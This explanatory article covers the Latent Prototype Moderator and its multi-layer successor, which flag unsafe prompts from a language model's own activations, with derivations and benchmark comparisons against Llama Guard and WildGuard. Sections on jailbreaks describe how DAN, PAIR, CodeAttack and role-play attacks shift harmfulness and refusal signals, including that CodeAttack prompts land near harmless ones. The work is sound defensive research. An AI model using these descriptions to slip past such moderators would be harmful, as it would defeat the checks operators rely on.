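# The Latent Prototype Moderator: detecting unsafe prompts from a language model's own activations

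## Evidence that models register unsafe prompts they still answer

The Latent Prototype Moderator (LPM) classifies prompts as safe or unsafe before a large language model answers them, without needing a second model to read the text. As the language model processes a prompt, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers. LPM compares one of those lists with two stored averages, one for known safe prompts and one for known unsafe prompts, and gives the prompt the label of the closer average. Maciej Chrabąszcz, Filip Szatkowski, Bartosz Wójcik, Jan Dubiński, Tomasz Trzciński and Sebastian Cygert developed the method.

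The work began with a February 2025 workshop paper, *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but...* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether small classifiers could detect unsafe prompts from a model's activations. The next version, *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July with Cygert as an additional author. It replaced the classifiers with averages of the activations and named the method the Latent Prototype Moderator (LPM). *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* followed in February 2026 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. It introduces the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which combines verdicts from several of the model's layers, whereas LPM uses only one.

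### Hidden states and moderation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's vector, and the revised vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Meta's Llama3-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers.

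In models of this kind, a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its reply from that token, so information relevant to how to reply should be present there.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make the model comply, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. Input moderation checks the prompt without relying on the model to refuse. The usual tool is a guard model, a second language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known.

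Two measures recur in this research. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the moderator flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Papers usually multiply F1 by 100. The true negative rate is the share of harmless prompts that pass unflagged. Both metrics are necessary because an overcautious moderator can still get a misleadingly high F1. On a test set that is half harmful, a moderator that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 67 even though its true negative rate is zero.

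### The workshop experiments

Chrabąszcz and colleagues observed that most existing methods for making models safer either reduced the model's quality or worked poorly on data unlike what their developers had tuned them on. They also noticed that even plain language models detect unsafe prompts and may still give unsafe responses to them. They therefore proposed using a lightweight classifier to pick out the unsafe prompts and sending only those to a "safe" version of the model. All other prompts go to the ordinary version, so that ordinary users lose nothing in quality.

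Such a design depends on keeping false alarms rare. If 100 prompts in 10,000 are harmful, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 99 false alarms, about as many as there are harmful prompts, and one that wrongly flags 10% raises 990. The group compared several classifier architectures and prompting techniques, and found that a classifier reading only the final hidden state of the last token detected malicious prompts well and raised few false alarms on harmless data.

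The researchers also trained classifiers on hidden states from different layers. Which of the later layers they used made little difference, and they concluded that information about safety is present at most stages of a model's processing.

### Labelling a prompt unsafe and then answering it

In their July 2025 paper, Chrabąszcz and colleagues had Llama, Mistral and OLMo models label prompts as safe or unsafe, and also let them respond. All three models answered prompts that they had labelled unsafe. A plot of the hidden states showed harmful and harmless prompts in two distinct clusters, which suggested the method of using each cluster's average to represent its class.

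Figures from *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* indicate the size of the gap. They come from the test portion of WildGuardMix, a labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts. A guard model called WildGuard judged the replies.

| Model | Harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply | F1 of MLPM reading the same model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 21% | 88.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 36% | 88.0 |
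| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 86.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 87.6 |

Mistral-7B gave harmful replies almost four times as often as OLMo2-7B, yet its hidden states were nearly as useful for detecting unsafe prompts. Among these four models at least, a model's ability to separate harmful prompts internally seems to have little to do with how often it refuses them.

If a model can label prompts, the simplest moderator would just ask it, but the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. The MLPM paper tested ten wordings and found a mean F1 of 75 for Llama, 72 for Mistral and 75 for OLMo. With the best wording chosen separately for each dataset, the scores rose to 83, 86 and 86, but an operator facing new prompts could not count on making that choice, because it requires knowing the test results. MLPM still did better on the same models, at 88 to 90. *False Sense of Security* (2025), however,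 reports very high accuracy for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models questioned directly, on its own benign and malicious datasets. Still, a moderator that gains or loses ten points with a change of phrasing is hard to rely on, and it also has to run the model an extra time for each prompt.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The cluster of "harmful" prompts might still be a cluster of prompts the model is about to refuse, since a chat model refuses many harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones.

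To examine such questions, researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states. They average the hidden states of prompts that have some property, subtract the average for prompts that lack it, and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-} \rVert}$$

Researchers can test whether the direction $v$ affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs. Earlier work found a refusal direction this way. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them refusing harmful ones.

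Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness has its own direction. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the turn, and they had noticed that models refuse far less often when those tokens are missing. So they compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the one at the last token of the whole prompt. Both positions can draw on the entire instruction.

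Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the instruction and at the end of the whole prompt. At each position, they computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, the wrongly accepted requests were closer to the accepted cluster and the wrongly refused requests to the refused one. The hidden states thus grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model would refuse at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had little in common. In the team's slides, the cosine similarity between them for Llama 2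 was only around 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

A steering test supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, such as baking a cake, the model answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues conceded that the refusal direction may only make words of refusal more likely. The objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the finding about harmfulness.

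The result raises a difficulty for LPM, which reads the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. But the figures for Mistral-7B show that LPM's successor, MLPM, cannot be detecting only the model's final decision. Mistral gave harmful replies to 78% of the harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged only the prompts it was going to refuse would have caught at most 22% of them, for an F1 of no more than about 36, whereas MLPM scored 87.6. Either some information about harmfulness remains at the end of the prompt, or the model has a slight tendency to refuse that is too weak to change its reply but strong enough to detect. The clustering result does not exclude either possibility. Its reference clusters contained only refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, while LPM's unsafe average includes harmful prompts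 whether or not the model refused them.

Later work suggests that the choice of layer also matters. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that detects harm about equally well across languages but refuses more often in some than in others. The model detected harm in its middle layers. The change in hidden states that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. In the late layers, which LPM reads by default, a detector therefore has to find the harm signal alongside a much larger refusal signal.

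### Jailbreaks that weaken the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues concluded that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Their detector, Latent Guard, makes use of this by classifying prompts according to the harmfulness clusters. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of prompts that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

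*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), however, found that successful jailbreaks sharply reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested. There were exceptions, such as a role-play attack that succeeded about 97% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but reduced the signal much less.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared how three attacks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B, using directions derived from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. DAN, which gives the model a persona, left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed refusal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero but left refusal active, even though the attack still worked. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both signals, and its prompts landed close to harmless ones.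 Only DAN fits the pattern of a model that registers the harm and answers anyway.

The signal can return once the model starts writing its reply. When Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the averages for DAN and PAIR replies were close to those for ordinary harmful text. The averages for CodeAttack replies were also separated from those for harmless replies, though less clearly. A moderator that reads only the prompt cannot use this evidence, but it is not limited to the two directions in the study and may find other traces of an attack.

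### What separable clusters leave open

A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, takes a weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers and compares it with a threshold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it can perfectly divide any 4,097 points in general position, however they are labeled, so only accuracy on prompts outside the training data means much. The evidence from such prompts is good and comes from several groups. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99 on WildJailbreak, 83 on BeaverTails and 84 on Aegis 2.0 for small classifiers that read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It concludes that the safety information is linearly separable, but its result does not quite establish this, because the classifiers have 12.6 million parameters, far more than the 4,097 a linear probe on those hidden states would need.

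Accurate detection shows that a model's activations contain information that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, but not that the model uses it. The steering experiments are better evidence of use, because changing the hidden state changed the answer. Detection also doesn't show which property of the prompts the classifier has found. In *False Sense of Security*, malicious prompts and cleaned versions of them clustered together despite their different meanings, so wording may account for part of the separation.

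The July 2025 paper uses the word "understanding" in its title, but understanding would require more than this. At the least, the signal would have to follow the harm in a request when the wording changes, across different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. That variation is a difficulty for a method that represents everything unsafe by one average. They also left open whether safety training teaches models what harm is or mostly teaches them when to refuse. An exploratory study, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, suggests it does some of each. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, before any training to refuse, modestly steered the finished chat model, and directions from after that stage steered it much more.

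## How LPM turns a hidden state into a verdict

LPM starts from a set of prompts labeled safe or unsafe, normally the training portion of WildGuardMix. The operator runs each prompt through the language model once, without generating a reply, and keeps the last token's hidden state at the final layer, since that state can depend on the whole prompt. For Llama3-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers per prompt. The remaining steps are statistics on these lists and don't change the language model.

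### Averages and distances

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of prompt $i$ and $y_i$ its label. The prototype of a class $c$ (safe or harmful) is the average of that class's $N_c$ hidden states:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i$$

The simplest rule would give a new prompt the label of whichever prototype is nearer in straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Researchers in image recognition have long used such nearest-class-mean classifiers. *Distance-Based Image Classification* (2013) used one with a distance measure learned from the data, and it compared well with a more flexible method on over a million images in 1,000 classes.

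Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, which is a poor fit for hidden states that spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A gap of one unit means little where prompts routinely differ by ten, and a lot where they rarely differ by a tenth. Mahalanobis distance allows for this. It uses a covariance matrix, which records how the hidden states vary around their own class average:

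$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$d_c(h)^2 = (h-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

LPM estimates a single covariance matrix for both classes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) had already applied class averages and a shared covariance matrix to the activations of image classifiers. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own trained output layer.

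### Inverting a very large matrix

The distance formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is hard to get with thousands of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer than 4,098 examples, there are always directions in which the examples don't vary, so the matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more examples, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because some directions will show a tiny variance by chance. The formula divides by that variance, which inflates any gap along those directions.

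Kubokawa and Srivastava (2008), in *Estimation of the precision matrix of a singular Wishart distribution*, worked out estimators for data of this kind. LPM uses a ridge-type version, the same one that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-free CLIP-based Adaptation*, used to classify images with the image-and-text model CLIP:

$$\widehat{\Sigma^{-1}} = D\left((N-1)\hat\Sigma + \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)\,I_D\right)^{-1}$$

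Here $D$ is the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of examples, $I_D$ the identity matrix, and $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ the sum of the variances over all dimensions. The second term puts a floor under every variance. To see the effect, let $\bar v$ be the average variance per dimension, so that the sum is $D\bar v$. In a direction where the examples have variance $\lambda$, the estimated inverse is

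$$\frac{D}{(N-1)\lambda + D\bar v}$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, the formula gives $1/\bar v$, as though the variance in that direction were average. The floor matters less as the number of examples grows. In a direction of average variance, it makes up about 80% of the denominator with 1,000 examples and about 4% with 100,000. The formula has no setting for the operator to tune.

### From distances to a probability

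Suppose that the hidden states of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around their prototype, that both clouds have the same shape, and that the two classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a prompt is harmful:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid h) = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{harm}}(h)^2/2}}{e^{-d_{\text{harm}}(h)^2/2}+e^{-d_{\text{safe}}(h)^2/2}}$$

The probability exceeds one half exactly when the harmful prototype is the nearer one. (In the MLPM paper Chrabąszcz and colleagues print the exponent without the minus sign and the square. Taken literally, that version would favour the farther prototype.)

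A case with two dimensions instead of 4,096 shows what the covariance matrix changes. Put the safe prototype at $(0, 0)$ and the harmful one at $(2, 1)$. Let the first coordinate have a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, with no correlation between them, and take a new prompt at $h = (2,\ 0.2)$. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$d_{\text{safe}}^2 = \frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.25} = 1.16, \qquad d_{\text{harm}}^2 = \frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{0.8^2}{0.25} = 2.56$$

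| Measure | To the safe prototype | To the harmful prototype | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.01 | 0.80 | harmful |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.16 | 2.56 | safe |

The prompt is two units from the safe prototype along the first coordinate, but prompts vary so widely on that coordinate that this is only one standard deviation. It is 0.8 units from the harmful prototype along the second coordinate, which is 1.6 standard deviations. LPM therefore estimates the probability of harm at about 0.33 and lets the prompt through.

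That 0.33 is better read as a score than as a frequency, because the formula assumes that half of all prompts are harmful. If only one in a hundred were, Bayes' rule would give the same prompt a probability of about 0.005. The ridge estimate also distorts the figure. When examples far outnumber dimensions, it approaches the true inverse multiplied by $D/(N-1)$, which shrinks all squared distances by the same factor. This moves the probabilities towards one half without changing which prototype is nearer. An operator who wants fewer false alarms, or fewer misses, therefore has to set the threshold by testing it on labelled prompts.

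### A linear probe without gradient descent

Expanding the two squared distances produces the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ in both of them. Because the classes share a covariance matrix, the term cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other, and what remains is linear in $h$:

$$\tfrac12\left(d_{\text{safe}}^2-d_{\text{harm}}^2\right) = w^\top h + b$$

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}), \qquad b = -\tfrac12\left(\mu_{\text{harm}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{\text{safe}}\right)$$

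So LPM is a linear probe with weights $w$ and threshold $-b$. In the two-dimensional example, $w = (0.5,\ 4)$ and $b = -2.5$. The score is $1 + 0.8 - 2.5 = -0.7$, and the logistic function $1/(1+e^{0.7})$ gives the same 0.33. Statisticians call the method linear discriminant analysis, while recent machine-learning papers such as *LE-GDA* (2026) tend to call it Gaussian discriminant analysis with a shared covariance. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the squared terms would not cancel and the boundary would be curved.

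Cancelling the term removes information about how far the prompt is from both prototypes. Take a prompt at $(40, 0)$ in the same example. Its squared distances are 400 from the safe prototype and 365 from the harmful one, so it resembles neither class, yet the formula gives a probability of harm above 0.9999999. Lee and colleagues used the distance to the nearest class to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. An operator could compute the same distance from LPM's averages and covariance matrix, but LPM doesn't use it to reach a verdict.

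Chrabąszcz and colleagues call LPM "training-free" because the formula gives the weights of the equivalent linear probe directly, without gradient descent. Linear probes are usually fitted with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on the labelled examples. The workshop paper instead trained a small neural network on Mistral's hidden states, with a middle layer four times their size and about 67 million weights. LPM still learns from labelled examples, so mistakes in the labels shift its averages.

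Skipping the optimisation seems to cost nothing in accuracy. Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted several standard classifiers and compared their F1 scores, averaged over eight datasets of harmful prompts. (Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.)

| Model | LPM | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 86.25 | 84.51 | 85.44 | 84.31 | 86.02 |
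| Mistral-7B | 84.18 | 84.32 | 83.93 | 82.09 | 82.15 |
| OLMo2-7B | 89.44 | 86.82 | 87.24 | 87.63 | 89.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.36 | 84.36 | 84.02 | 82.69 | 84.47 |

LPM leads on three of the four models, and logistic regression leads by 0.14 points on Mistral. Both methods draw a flat boundary, so LPM's advantage of up to 2.6 points must come from its choice of weights rather than a more flexible rule. A likely explanation is that many boundaries in 4,096 dimensions separate the training prompts almost equally well, and logistic regression picks one that overfits them, while LPM's averaging and its lower limit on the variances reduce overfitting. The more flexible classifiers don't benefit from their flexibility, which is consistent with the clusters being roughly linearly separable.

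### Prototypes for new kinds of risk

A guard model needs more fine-tuning to cover a kind of harm that its developers left out, but an operator using prototypes can instead add an average of the hidden states from examples of that harm. The July 2025 paper calls its version of this method hierarchical prototypes. New material gets its own prototypes, grouped under safe or unsafe, and a prompt takes the label of its nearest prototype's group.

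Lee and colleagues had set out the procedure for image classes. They averaged the activations of the new class, computed its covariance, and mixed that into the shared matrix. With $C$ classes already in place, the update is

$$\hat\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\hat\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\hat\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

Nobody has to run the old examples through the model again. Extra prototypes also let the boundary between safe and unsafe consist of several flat pieces, one for each neighbouring pair of prototypes, instead of a single flat one. This partly addresses the problem raised by Zhao and colleagues, who found different harmfulness directions for different categories of risk.

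It is less clear how well the prototypes distinguish those categories. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried MLPM with 15 classes, one for safe prompts and 14 for the harm categories in WildGuardMix. It put 65 to 67% of prompts in the right class and correctly classified 81 to 85% as safe or unsafe. Harmless prompts make up 56% of WildGuardMix's test portion, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would score 56% on the 15-class task. The category labels might help someone sort through flagged prompts, but they are too inaccurate to apply a different policy to each category.

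### Combining several layers

LPM reads the final layer by default, which isn't always the best choice. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested each layer separately, no single one came out ahead across models and datasets. MLPM avoids the choice by repeating LPM's calculation at every layer, with separate prototypes and a separate covariance matrix for each, and combining the results in a weighted sum:

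$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell} a_\ell\, s_\ell$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the output of the calculation at layer $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ is a weight learned from labelled prompts. Training uses L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to $\sum_\ell |a_\ell|$ that pushes the weights of unhelpful layers to exactly zero. MLPM did best with a strong penalty that left only a small subset of layers in use. The largest weights were on the middle layers for Mistral, Llama and Qwen, and on the last layers for OLMo2.

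The design closely follows Lee and colleagues, who also summed scores across layers and fitted the weights by logistic regression. Because its weights are learned, MLPM cannot claim to be training-free as LPM does, and the 2026 title no longer includes the phrase. MLPM needs very little training, though, with only one weight to learn per layer, or 32 for Llama3-8B.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how much the distance and the extra layers each contribute, again using average F1 over the eight datasets. The third row is LPM and the fourth is MLPM.

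| Distance | Layers | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Euclidean | several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of distance. At the last layer, replacing Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance adds between 5.8 and 10.4 points, and then using several layers adds another 0.6 to 3.4. On HarmBench, a test set of 239 prompts that are all harmful, Llama's F1 scores correspond to 161 prompts caught with Euclidean distance and 235 with Mahalanobis distance. One exception is a moderation dataset from OpenAI, where Llama's best score of the four came from Euclidean distance over several layers, at 76.0 against 72.9 for MLPM.

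Part of the modest gain from using several layers comes from reading a better layer than the last one. For each model, Chrabąszcz and colleagues also picked the single layer that scored highest on the test data. MLPM beat it by 0.87 points for Llama, 0.57 for Mistral, 0.45 for OLMo2 and 0.07 for Qwen. For Mistral, moving from the last layer to the best one accounts for 2.8 points of MLPM's 3.4-point gain. This comparison somewhat understates MLPM's advantage, since someone choosing a layer in advance wouldn't have the test results. But an operator with a few hundred spare labelled prompts could try LPM at each layer and might well get close to MLPM's score.

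Combining layers helped far more in the image work. Lee and colleagues trained a network on one set of photographs and had it detect images from a different dataset. At a setting that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the basic method caught 54.5% of the unfamiliar ones, and combining layers raised this to 91.5%. Early layers of an image network hold details of texture and colour that the final layer may have discarded, and these can help identify unfamiliar images. With unsafe prompts, a single well-chosen layer seems to hold nearly all of the usable signal.

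The choice of token matters about as much as the choice of layer. Using the average of all the prompt tokens' hidden states instead of the last token's lowered MLPM's score by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

### Computing cost

The language model has to read the prompt anyway before it can answer, so the only added computation is the weighted sum. On Llama3-8B, Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured 0.21 milliseconds for MLPM with all 32 layers, about half a percent of the 39.5 milliseconds the model took to read a 256-token prompt. With a single layer, as in LPM, the calculation took 0.13 milliseconds. This added time doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, while the reading time does, reaching 118 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens. Reading the 256-token prompt requires more than eight million times as many arithmetic operations as MLPM. The gap in measured time is much smaller, probably because even a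 trivial calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond to start on a graphics processor.

Memory use is also small. Chrabąszcz and colleagues put it at about 24 kilobytes per layer, or 768 kilobytes for all 32 layers, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model. It is this low because the operator can discard the covariance matrix after computing the weights. An operator who plans to add prototypes later would want to keep the matrix, which takes about 34 megabytes per layer at the same numerical precision.

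In the workshop paper, linear probes on Mistral detected unsafe prompts accurately from about the 15th of its 32 layers onwards. A moderator placed there might save further computation by stopping an unsafe prompt before the model runs roughly the last half of its layers.

All these figures assume that the operator can read the activations of the model that serves the users, as a company can when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines. A customer who uses a model through an interface that returns only text would have to run a second, open model to supply the hidden states. The customer would then pay to process every prompt a second time, which would cost more than computing the weighted sum.

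## Benchmark results against Llama Guard and other guard models

A guard model takes far more compute to run than LPM, so an operator has reason to choose one only if it is more accurate or does something LPM can't. Llama Guard is the usual point of comparison.

### How Llama Guard works

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama2-7B to answer a written moderation question. The model's input contains an instruction to check either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of hazards with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. It generates "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the hazards involved. The probability of that first word serves as a score.

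Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for training and testing Llama Guard, using six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The researchers sometimes removed an unsafe example's hazard from the list and relabelled the example "safe", to teach the model to follow whatever list it was given.

An operator can therefore change the policy by rewriting the list. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.837 without any adaptation, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in its list, and 0.872 with a few examples of each category added. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. (These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds and has a maximum of 1.)

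Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), so it belongs to the same model family as the Llama3-8B whose activations LPM uses.

### Average scores

Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored moderators by F1 on eight datasets with harmful prompts and by true negative rate on seven with only harmless prompts. The LPM scores below come from their comparison of distances and layers.

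The right-hand column leaves out WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, whose prompts are the most similar to LPM's training examples. The scores in the row for flagging every prompt depend only on the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each dataset.

| Moderator | Average F1, eight datasets | Average F1, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| LPM on OLMo2-7B | 89.44 | 88.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.93 | 87.7 |
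| LPM on Llama3-8B | 86.25 | 85.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (IBM) | 85.62 | 83.9 |
| LPM on Qwen3-8B | 85.36 | 85.0 |
| LPM on Mistral-7B | 84.18 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.56 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 74.18 | 78.8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 73.10 | 77.7 |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8 | 68.3 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 67.63 | 74.1 |

LPM beats every version of Llama Guard on all four models, leading Llama Guard 3 by 4.6 to 9.9 points. It beats WildGuard only when it uses OLMo2's activations. The first Llama Guard scores below a moderator that flags everything, though flagging everything scores well here because several of the datasets are mostly or entirely harmful.

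### Where LPM gains and loses

The lead over Llama Guard 3 is uneven. These are the F1 scores for LPM on Llama3-8B:

| Dataset | Harmful / harmless prompts | Flagging everything | Llama Guard 3 | LPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 / 210 | 95.0 | 67.83 | 91.19 |
| ToxicChat | 362 / 2,491 | 22.5 | 54.11 | 64.82 |
| Aegis | 233 / 126 | 78.7 | 71.74 | 82.08 |
| WildGuardMix | 754 / 945 | 61.5 | 76.76 | 85.39 |
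| XSTest | 197 / 249 | 61.3 | 88.52 | 94.85 |
| HarmBench | 239 / 0 | 100 | 98.94 | 99.16 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 / 0 | 100 | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 / 1,158 | 47.4 | 79.11 | 73.02 |

WildJailbreak accounts for 44% of LPM's overall lead. All its test prompts, including the harmless ones, use jailbreak tactics. The F1 scores and the dataset's size imply that Llama Guard 3 caught between 51% and 57% of the harmful prompts, while LPM caught between 84% and 93%. But flagging every prompt would have produced a higher F1 than LPM's, so the scores show little about how often either system wrongly flags harmless prompts.

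Earlier versions of Llama Guard had the same weakness. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) split the WildGuardMix test prompts by style and found that Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 on plainly worded prompts but 46.1 on adversarial ones.

HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so F1 on them depends entirely on recall. LPM and Llama Guard 3 scored nearly the same on both. LPM caught one more HarmBench prompt than Llama Guard 3, and each caught 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests.

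### The effect of the training data

LPM's training data gives it an advantage on two of the eight datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Its training examples come from WildGuardMix, and Rao and colleagues wrote that dataset's adversarial prompts with WildTeaming, the framework that also produced WildJailbreak. WildTeaming collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations and combines several of them to disguise a plain request. WildGuard's F1 on adversarial test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1 when the team removed such prompts from its training data.

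Without the two related datasets, LPM's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 6.7 to 3.6 points on Llama3-8B and from 4.6 to 1.2 points on Mistral. The remaining six aren't fully independent of the training data either. WildGuardMix includes harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories and draws on some of the same older safety data as the Aegis training set.

WildGuard is a better-controlled comparison because it is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on WildGuardMix. It beats LPM on Mistral on all eight datasets, by an average of 4.8 points, with the largest gap on ToxicChat (70.1 against 56.9). MLPM on Mistral comes much closer, at 87.55 against WildGuard's 88.93. So with similar training data and a similar model, full fine-tuning beats a single layer's prototypes, and much of LPM's lead over Llama Guard 3 probably comes from WildGuardMix.

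LPM on OLMo2 outperforms WildGuard by half a point. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both OLMo2 and the WildGuardMix dataset, and OLMo2's safety training may have included prompts similar to the dataset's.

### Different definitions of harm

Llama Guard also follows its own list of hazards, which doesn't match the labels in most of these datasets. Inan and colleagues warned that such mismatches make guard models hard to compare, and Rao and colleagues made the same point about their own test set.

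The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how much a guard model's F1 score can depend on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. Switching the same 8-billion-parameter model from loose to strict raised its F1 on Aegis from 76.0 to 91.4 but lowered it on OpenAI Moderation from 81.3 to 68.8.

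LPM and Llama Guard 3 differ in the same way on those two datasets, with LPM 10 points ahead on Aegis and 6 behind on OpenAI Moderation. Part of the difference may therefore come from strictness rather than skill at detecting harm. Strictness does not explain the ToxicChat results well, though, because strict mode lowered Qwen3Guard's score by 14 points there, while LPM leads Llama Guard 3 by 11.

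Human annotators also disagree about which prompts are harmful. Three people judged each prompt in the WildGuardMix test set, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that MLPM misclassified 24% of the prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination whichever of the four language models it used. The same was true of 19% of the prompts with sexual content, but none of those about cyberattacks or physical violence. Some of the errors in the subtler categories may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

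### Other methods that read activations

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* also compares MLPM with two earlier activation-based classifiers, one by Abdelnabi and colleagues and one by Ayub and Majumdar. Its figures for them are inconsistent. On OLMo2, the better of the two scores 87.35 in the main results and 89.37 in the appendix, so MLPM leads by either 2.8 or 0.8 points.

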